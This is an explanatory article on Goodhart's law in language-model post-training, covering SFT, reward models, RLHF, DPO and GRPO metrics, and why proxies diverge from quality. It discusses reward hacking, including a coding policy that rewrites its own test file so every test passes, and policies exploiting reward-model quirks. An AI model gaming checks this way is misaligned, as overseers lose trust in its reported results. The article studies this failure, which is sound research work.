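# Goodhart's law in language-model post-training: why training metrics and output quality diverge

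## Post-training and the numbers it produces

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes a language model's answers. It covers supervised fine-tuning on written examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. It turns a model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and uses tools. Developers want high output quality, meaning answers that are good for the people and tasks they serve. No program can measure quality directly from a text, so developers optimize proxies, which are measurable quantities such as the probability the model gives to a good reference answer, or the score from a second network that imitates human judgement. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy and the quality it stands for to diverge under enough optimization.

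A small experiment illustrates how training metrics and output quality can diverge. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B to handle simulated customer-service conversations in four domains: airline, retail, telecom and banking. The training data were 161 pairs of actions, a better and a worse one for the same moment in a conversation, and Tang tried 16 settings of one training method. With one setting, the model ranked the better action first in 94% of pairs, and the gap between the two, which starts at zero, reached 5.05. The setting that Tang kept had a gap of only 2.83, with 93% of pairs in the right order. The kept model raised the average task reward from 0.338 to 0.355, while the model with the wider gap suffered what Tang calls catastrophic forgetting on airline and retail tasks.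 The evidence is thin, since it covers one model and has no error bars, but anyone choosing by those two numbers would have chosen the worse model. A third number in the log was a sign of the problem, though explaining why requires some background.

### From tokens to whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

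$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where the model being trained is called the policy. It is written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts.

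The product of hundreds of probabilities is extremely small, so software adds their logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the response. Suppose response A has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Its probability is 0.2 and its log-likelihood is ln 0.2, or −1.61. Response B has six tokens, each with probability 0.7, so its log-likelihood is −2.14. A has the higher sum, but dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.54 for A and −0.36 for B, so B ranks higher on the average. Researchers use both sums and averages, sometimes within one project. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained two of their three methods on sums and reported averages for all three.

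Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood per token. A has a perplexity of 1.71 and B of 1.43, as if the model had been choosing among that many equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means that the model assigned the text a higher probability per token.

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, whichever token comes next:

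$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. A model can have low entropy and be confidently wrong, because the formula doesn't account for whether an answer is correct.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest kind of post-training starts from a dataset $D$ of prompts and reference answers, which people or stronger models have written. Its loss, the number that training drives down, is the negative log-likelihood of those answers:

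$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset. Minimizing this loss means making the reference answers as probable as possible, token by token. The loss weights every token equally, so it doesn't distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless choice of synonym, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) pointed out. During training, the model predicts each token from the previous tokens of the reference answer, a practice called teacher forcing, but in use it has to continue from the tokens it has generated itself.

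### Preference training

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 such judgements on summaries of Reddit posts. The judgements were noisy. The hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

To turn choices into scores, the field relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a score $r$, and that the chance of a person preferring the chosen response $y_w$ to the rejected response $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

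$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability, so a reward score has no meaningful zero.

A reward model is a network that learns such scores from the pairs. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs by adding a layer with a single output to an already fine-tuned language model, and trained it with this loss:

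$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Minimizing this loss trains the reward model to score the chosen response above the rejected one, with a wider gap when more people agree on the choice. The subscript $\phi$ denotes the reward model's weights, which stay fixed in the next stage.

That stage trains the policy to write responses with high scores while staying near the reference model. The loss is the negative of a reward with a penalty:

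$$L_{\text{RLHF}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, averaged over prompts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

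Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with a score of 1.5 and B with a score of 0.5. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, so its average reward is 1.0. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1 has an average reward of 1.4. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. With β at 0.5, its penalized reward is 1.22. A policy that always answers A has an average reward of 1.5 and a divergence of 0.69 nats, so its penalized reward is only 1.15. The penalized reward is highest when the probability of A is about 0.88. Stiennon and colleagues included such a penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

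Nobody can list every possible response, so training uses a sample. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the software subtracts the penalty from each score. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected and lowers it for the rest, with a limit on the size of each update.

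Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops both the reward model and the sampling. It starts from a mathematical fact about the penalized objective, namely that the best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The 88% above comes from this formula. Solved for the reward, it gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences, so the constant cancels, and the policy's own probabilities can take the place of the reward model. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of a response. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this margin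 in it:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = r_w - r_l$$

Here $m$ is the reward margin, and $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

Before training, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. In the two-response case, with A as the chosen response and β at 0.5, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1 has implicit rewards of 0.29 for A and −0.80 for B. The margin is 1.10, and the loss has fallen to 0.29. Some papers, including *What Is Missing* (2026), leave β out of the implicit reward, so margins from different projects are not always on the same scale.

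Minimizing the DPO loss trains the policy to rank the pairs in the dataset more firmly, but as *SynPO* (2025) notes, this does not necessarily make its answers better. In the two-response case, A can gain only the probability that B loses. A real policy spreads its probability over many more responses, so both members of a pair can become less likely while the margin widens, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The third number in Tang's log, the implicit reward of the chosen actions, was −1.16 in the run with the margin of 5.05, so training had made the correct actions less likely than they were at the start. It was +0.03 in the run that Tang kept.

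### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

For some tasks a program can check the result. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the tests for a piece of code, and returns a reward $R$, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then has no need of a learned judge. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several responses to each prompt and compares each with the rest of its group. In simplified form, for a group of $G$ responses:

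$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The number $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and training treats it as a constant. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Minimizing the loss makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and this loss has no gradient for that prompt. In practice, implementations also limit how far a token's probability can move in one update, and many add the KL penalty.

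This often works well. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) used GRPO to raise a four-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81.7% to 94.6% within 100 steps.

A reinforcement-learning loss is a poor gauge of progress because the advantages in each group of responses sum to zero, however good or bad the responses are. Engineers therefore watch the average reward, but it can also be misleading. In the PPO runs reported in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the policy's behaviour correspondingly better.

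### Objectives, diagnostics and evaluations

A training run produces dozens of numbers that serve different purposes. A training objective is the quantity that the optimizer adjusts the model to improve. A diagnostic is a number that engineers log to see whether a run is healthy. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement-learning system for mathematical reasoning, monitors response length, reward and entropy in this way. An evaluation is a measurement people use to decide whether the resulting model is good. The objective and the evaluation can diverge even when a program scores the outputs. While training a search agent, Verma saw the training reward hold at 0.50 as the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

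The usual metric for open-ended answers is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a fixed opponent's. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

 

When the judge is a reward model, researchers can also apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the two responses' scores to get a win probability for each prompt, then average these probabilities. Suppose the policy's response scores 1.5 against the opponent's 0.5 on one prompt, and 1.0 against 4.0 on another. The win rate is 50%, but the win probabilities are 73% and 5%, which average 39%. Both measures depend on the judge, so both are proxies.

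An evaluation benchmark can also end up being used to select settings. Tang ran all 16 settings on the full benchmark and kept the one with the highest reward, so part of the gain from 0.338 to 0.355 may be luck.

The numbers also differ in the text they are based on. Some describe how the model rates fixed texts that were written before training began, while others describe text that the policy generates.

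| Number | Usual job | Text behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood or perplexity of reference answers | Objective, diagnostic | Fixed |
| DPO loss | Objective | Fixed pairs |
| Implicit reward, reward margin | Diagnostic | Fixed pairs |
| Reward-model score or program-checked reward | Objective | Generated |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Penalty in the objective, diagnostic | Generated |
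| Token entropy | Diagnostic | Either |
| Response length | Diagnostic | Generated |
| Win rate, task accuracy | Evaluation | Generated |

Preference pairs count as fixed even when the model wrote them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, sampled database queries from their fine-tuned models, ran them to see which were correct, and built DPO pairs from the results. The pairs then stayed the same while the policy changed. DPO lowered query accuracy in six of the ten models they tested.

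The text a policy generates changes as the policy is trained, so a reward model must keep scoring responses unlike any in its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) offers this as one explanation for rewards that rise while quality falls.

Shi and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with DPO and tracked the difference in log-likelihood between the better and worse responses in fixed validation pairs. During training, they also had the model answer 433 prompts and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of other models. The settings with the largest likelihood gaps did not give the best answers, and where the gap grew too large, the model's probability of winning these comparisons fell after about 1,000 steps.

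## Goodhart's law, told apart from bugs and overfitting

Goodhart's law is one possible explanation when a likelihood gap widens and the answers get worse, as in the runs by Shi and colleagues. Faulty code and overfitting can produce the same pattern, but they need different remedies. The law's meaning has changed since the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975.

### From monetary policy to a general adage

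Goodhart was discussing British monetary policy when he wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it to control events. He later called this "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on audits of British universities. Strathern was drawing on a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin.

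Goodhart's original sentence describes a relationship between two quantities, such as the money supply and prices, that weakens when a government tries to use one to control the other. In the popular version, a single measure becomes worse at separating good from bad once people start aiming at it. Exam results, for example, are less informative about students once everyone prepares for the exam.

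Neither version implies that results on the goal itself get worse. The popular wording applies once a reward score can no longer separate good answers from very good ones, even if training has improved every answer. Over-optimization is a stronger claim because it means quality falls while the proxy score still rises.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants.

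The regressional variant comes from ordinary measurement error. Selecting the highest score also selects for favourable errors, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. Tang, for example, chose the best of 16 training settings by benchmark reward, and rerunning the winner on new conversations would on average give a lower reward.

In the extremal variant, optimization moves the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the relationship may change beyond some threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the post-training example of policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Ordinary answers hardly ever contain such text, so the preference data include almost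 nothing to correct the quirk. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. It describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases.

The causal variant arises when someone acts on a correlation that doesn't reflect cause and effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Optimizing for that model's score then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

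The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. In post-training, the clearest candidate is a person, such as a labeler paid a fixed sum per comparison. The labeler can earn more by always picking the longer answer without reading either, and the dataset then records length instead of preference.

Some examples don't fit the classification neatly. Manheim and Garrabrant apply the causal variant only to interventions, where someone changes a variable directly. If a developer selects among finished answers and overlooks a common cause, they classify the result as regressional or extremal. The length example involves selection, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that it will look much like the regressional case in experiments.

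A coding policy that rewrites its own test file so that every test passes is even harder to classify. The failure is causal if we focus on the tampering, which resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who changes the grades. It's extremal if we focus on the fact that passing tests indicated correct code only while the tests stayed intact. Calling it adversarial also requires judging whether the policy has goals at all. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the forms often occur together, and they describe adversarial agents as working through the other three mechanisms, so "adversarial" describes who causes the failure rather than how it happens.

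### When more selection lowers quality

A small calculation shows how much damage measurement error can do by itself. Suppose each response has a quality $Q$ and the proxy adds noise $N$, where both are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

$$M = Q + N, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

The second formula follows from symmetry. $Q$ and $N$ have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any total.

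If we now sample 16 responses and keep the one with the highest proxy score, that score averages 2.50, because the highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77 and the proxy has a standard deviation of √2. The quality of that response averages 1.25, compared with 1.77 if we had selected on quality directly. The proxy overstates the gain by a factor of two, but quality still improves. It keeps improving on average with more samples, because expected quality is always half the expected best score, which keeps rising. Independent normal noise can reduce the gain from selection, but it never makes further selection harmful on average.

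For quality to fall, the noise has to be different. One possibility is noise that tends to be high when quality is low. Let $a$ be the variance of quality, $b$ the variance of the noise and $c$ their covariance. For normal variables with mean zero, expected quality at a proxy score of $m$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid M = m] = \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

The same coefficient appears in Majka and El-Mhamdi's *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). It is negative only if $c$ is below $-a$, which they rule out by assuming that quality varies more than the noise. Without that assumption, we could have $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$. The proxy's variance is still 2, so the best of 16 still scores 2.50, but the coefficient is −0.25 and expected quality is −0.62.

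The reward model could also have a rare flaw. In this case, 99% of responses still have independent normal noise, but the other 1% contain a phrase that makes the reward model score them at 10, although their quality is −3. As the number of samples grows, the phrase goes from seldom appearing to nearly always appearing.

| Responses sampled | Proxy, normal cases | Quality, independent noise | Quality, opposed noise | Proxy, rare flaw | Quality, rare flaw |
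|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | −0.36 | 1.79 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | −0.62 | 3.61 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −0.89 | 7.64 | −1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.15 | 10.00 | −3.00 |

Only the rare flaw produces the pattern people usually have in mind, in which quality rises and then falls. When quality and the proxy are jointly normal, this pattern cannot occur, because expected quality is a linear function of the proxy, so raising the proxy either always helps or always harms. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that, for a goal with an upper limit, heavy-tailed noise can produce the pattern even when the noise is independent of quality.

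With independent normal noise, the correlation between proxy and quality still shrinks towards zero among the very highest scorers. The proxy becomes less useful for distinguishing between them, as the popular wording of the law predicts, but stricter selection continues to help. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

### Four explanations for a good number and bad answers

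A model can score well on a metric while people dislike its answers, and this can happen in four ways. The code may have an implementation error, so that it computes something other than the intended formula. The model may have overfitted, so that it improves only on the training examples. The objective may be mismatched, so that it never favoured better answers. Or the metric may be a useful proxy that has been over-optimized, so that raising it further no longer improves the answers.

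A developer can look for implementation errors without measuring quality. For example, a loss mask determines which tokens count towards the loss. If the mask leaves out the marker that ends an answer, the loss on the other tokens can fall normally while the model never learns to stop. A developer can check for this error by listing the tokens that count in one example.

Using the wrong reference model in DPO usually causes the loss at the first step to differ from the expected 0.69. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers doesn't change that first loss, because every margin starts at zero in either order. The loss then falls and the margin rises as in a normal run, while the policy learns to prefer the worse answers. To catch the swap, someone has to read a few pairs in the order the loss function receives them. According to Lambert, a very large KL divergence can also be a sign of a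 bug, though it doesn't show which one.

Once we know the code matches the formula, we can test for overfitting by computing the same metric on new examples. If the DPO margin widens on the training pairs but shrinks on new pairs from the same source, the model has learned little beyond the training pairs. Shi and colleagues found that their likelihood gap still grew on validation pairs, so this kind of overfitting doesn't explain their result.

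That test does not rule out a mismatched objective or over-optimization. To tell these two apart, a developer needs to measure quality early in training or on answers from the starting model. If higher-scoring answers are no better even then, the objective was mismatched from the beginning. If an early checkpoint gives better answers than both the starting model and the final one, while the proxy kept rising on fresh prompts, the run has been over-optimized.

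| Explanation | Metric recomputed by hand | Metric on fresh examples | Quality of an early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation error | Disagrees with the log or the intended formula | Uninformative until fixed | Uninformative until fixed |
| Overfitting | Agrees | Stalls or worsens | Often better than the final model |
| Mismatched objective | Agrees | Improves | No better than the starting model |
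| Over-optimization | Agrees | Improves | Better than both the starting and final models |

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) draws a similar line between the last two. If someone optimizes the negative of the true reward, the true reward falls, but this is arguably not reward hacking, the exploitation of an imperfect reward, because the number was never a reasonable proxy. The paper's definition therefore requires a positive correlation with the true reward on the behaviour of the reference model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the second condition formally:

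$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $J_r$ is the average true reward and $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that is best according to the proxy $\tilde r$. The rare flaw meets both conditions. The proxy's correlation with quality is about 0.39 over all responses, yet a policy that always produced the flawed phrase would have a quality of −3. With the opposed noise, the correlation is −0.35 before any selection, so this proxy was mismatched.

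A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, described by Lambert, is a borderline case between over-optimization and overfitting. They split a preference dataset in two, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Lambert classes this as over-optimization. But he distinguishes overfitting as the case where both metrics measure the same task on different data, which is also true of these two reward models.

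These terms fit better when applied to one component at a time. The policy hasn't overfitted its prompts if it also gets high scores from the first reward model on new prompts. The reward model may have overfitted its half of the data. If so, training it on more pairs from the same labelers should postpone the divergence. A single run can therefore combine an overfitted reward model with an over-optimized policy. If both reward models kept giving high scores while people grew less satisfied, more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the labelers' judgements themselves would be at fault.

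El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law, with the loss on the training set as the proxy and the loss on all possible data as the goal. This is consistent, but it hides a practical difference. More data of the same kind fixes overfitting but not a mismatched objective.

### Why safe proxies are rare

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when an imperfect proxy is harmless. It defines a proxy as hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, a policy change that improves the proxy score cannot lower the true reward.

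"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning just the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two rooms more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either definitely cleans or definitely skips each room.

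This second proxy also fails if the robot can randomize its actions. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 versus 0.9) but has a lower true value (1 versus 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over the set of all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless one of these two conditions holds, some small shift in the frequencies raises one expected reward and lowers the other, and randomized policies can make small shifts in any direction. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy.

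For a finite list of policies, by contrast, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. Choosing among 16 saved checkpoints is such a case, but the available metric is not guaranteed to be unhackable.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text of limited length meets these assumptions if the state is everything written so far. More importantly, the theorem is about what could happen, since an unhackable proxy must rule out every bad pair of policies, including pairs that training would never visit. Skalse and colleagues warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and *Correlated Proxies* rejects their condition as too restrictive. The theorem is best read as a reason to check the policy after training, as Skalse and colleagues also recommend, and it does not estimate the risk in a particular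 run.

### Where a proxy turns harmful

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain when optimizing a proxy reward starts to do harm. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the proxy reward's direction for as long as it can.

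Suppose the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are 53° apart. While the point is inside the solid, it moves in the proxy's direction, and each unit of movement raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.6. When the point reaches a face, it has to slide along it. If the slide turns the path 74° from the proxy's direction, away from the true reward's, each unit still raises the proxy by 0.28. But the path is now 127° from the true reward's direction, so each unit lowers the true reward by 0.6. The true reward starts to fall because the limits on what a policy can do have turned the path, even though the proxy is unchanged.

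The same geometry gives a stopping rule. If the true reward's direction is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy's, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector, because at least one possible true reward within that angle would then be falling. In the example, that length is 1 and the threshold is 0.8, so training continues inside the solid and stops at the face.

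Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, including grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and environments with random transitions between states, where they could compute the true reward exactly. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward dropped from an earlier peak in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it guards against many possible true rewards, most of which are not the actual one. The guarantee also fails if the upper limit set on the angle is too low.

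Nobody has such a limit for a chatbot's reward model, and computing the frequencies for a large language model would take a lot of compute and give noisy estimates. So the account is more useful as an explanation than as a tool for post-training. It shows how a proxy can start as a good guide and become misleading, even if there is no bug and the proxy itself doesn't change.

### Does the law predict anything?

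A sceptic could object that "Goodhart's law" is only a name people give to failures afterwards, and would be partly right. The adage gives no way to tell how much optimization is too much. Karwowski and colleagues also found no drop in the true reward in 80.7% of cases, so a drop is far from inevitable.

The formal versions do make predictions. In the example with independent normal noise, one can predict before looking at the selected response that its quality will be about half its score. *Embedded Agency* suggests this kind of Bayesian correction for the regressional case. Under the polytope account, rewards a small angle apart should produce fewer drops.

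*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) predicts a ceiling on improvement. If true rewards are independent normal draws, the ceiling grows with the square root of either the KL divergence from the starting model or the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, whichever is smaller. With 300,000 comparisons, all relevant to the prompt, the ceiling stops rising at a divergence of about 13 nats.

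A developer can also test whether a diagnosis of over-optimization is correct. If it is, an earlier checkpoint gives better answers, and the proxy still rises on fresh prompts.

The objection still holds when the necessary inputs are missing. Each forecast depends on information that the training log doesn't contain, such as how the noise varies with quality or how far apart the two rewards are. Extremal failures are the hardest to foresee. In the example with the rare flaw, a developer who inspected 16 ordinary responses would have an 85% chance of seeing no flawed responses.

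## Log-likelihood of reference answers

Developers usually keep some prompts and reference answers out of supervised fine-tuning and compute the loss on them during training. This validation loss is usually averaged over tokens, and its exponential is the validation perplexity. In most of machine learning, people stop training when the validation loss starts to rise, but a language model's answers often keep improving well past that point.

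### How a better model can have a higher loss

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the reference answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." If each word and the full stop count as one token, the answer has seven tokens. Model A has learned the wording but not the fact. After "The capital of Australia is", it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 and "Sydney" 0.7. Model B gives "Canberra" 0.95 at the same point, but it gives "It's" a probability of 0.95 as the first token, which leaves only 0.05 for "The".

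| Reference token | Probability, A | Loss, A | Probability, B | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| "capital", "of", "Australia", "is" and the full stop | 0.90 each | 0.527 | 0.90 each | 0.527 |
| "Canberra" | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Total | | 2.241 | | 3.574 |
| Average per token | | 0.320 | | 0.511 |

If the software picks the most probable token at each step, A answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and B answers "It's Canberra", but B's loss is about 60% higher. The dataset has only one reference answer for this prompt, so an equally good answer in other words doesn't lower B's loss. Every token also has the same weight, so an unusual opening adds more to B's loss than the wrong city adds to A's.

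The logarithm adds to the problem because the loss on a single token has no upper limit. If B's probability for "The" falls from 0.05 to 0.005, its loss rises by another 2.30 while its answer stays the same. Training for many epochs, or passes through the data, tends to cause such drops by making a model more certain of its own wording. Suppose two wordings are equally good at some point in an answer, and the held-out references use each half the time. A model that gives each wording a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 there. A model that gives one of them a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 2.31, because its loss is 4.61 whenever the reference uses the other. A reader would find both models' answers equally good.

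Some serious faults, on the other hand, hardly affect the loss. Because of teacher forcing, which *RLSR* (2025) also lists as a weakness of supervised fine-tuning, the loss does not measure how the model recovers from its own mistakes. Suppose each token the model writes has a 0.1% chance of starting an endless repetitive loop. Only 14% of its 2,000-token answers would then avoid a loop, but the probability given to these bad tokens would add only about 0.001 per token to the validation loss.

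### Better answers at a higher validation loss

OpenAI's researchers met this problem when they fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They trained the supervised models, the first stage of InstructGPT, for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with answers from hired labelers. The models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, which would usually be a reason to go back to an early checkpoint, but further epochs improved both the reward-model score and people's preference ratings. The researchers chose their final supervised model by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

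*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) reports a similar pattern in a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, but so did the helpfulness grades, on a scale of 1 to 6, that ChatGPT gave the model's own answers. Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters showed similar trends. Zhou et al. write in the main text that perplexity "does not correlate with generation quality", and in an appendix they call the correlation negative, although perplexity and quality rose together.

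LIMA's evidence is weaker because perplexity and quality were measured on different prompts. Perplexity was measured only on forum answers, while the grades were for responses to test prompts that the researchers mostly wrote themselves. Some of the divergence could therefore reflect the model drifting away from the forums' style. Zhou and colleagues ultimately picked checkpoints by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts.

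The pattern still appears in models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how often the model saw each example. Olmo3-7B's average accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions was 17% after one epoch on 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples. Validation loss on 1,000 held-out examples rose substantially with the number of epochs.

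Much of that gain probably came from the models learning to finish their answers. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Whether the reference solutions were correct mattered little. In a smaller experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model on solutions with correct final answers and another on solutions with wrong ones. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong answers scored 40.0% on the 2024 competition problems, against 37.3% for the other. It also did better on the science questions, but slightly worse on the 2025 competition problems. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems. A low loss on such data would mean that a model closely imitates solutions with wrong final answers, so it would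 be a poor measure of correctness.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also reports that accuracy in mathematics and coding rose until about the fifth epoch. It attributes the benefit of some overfitting to exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use that teacher forcing creates. A plausible explanation is that a more certain model makes fewer mistakes that it then has to recover from.

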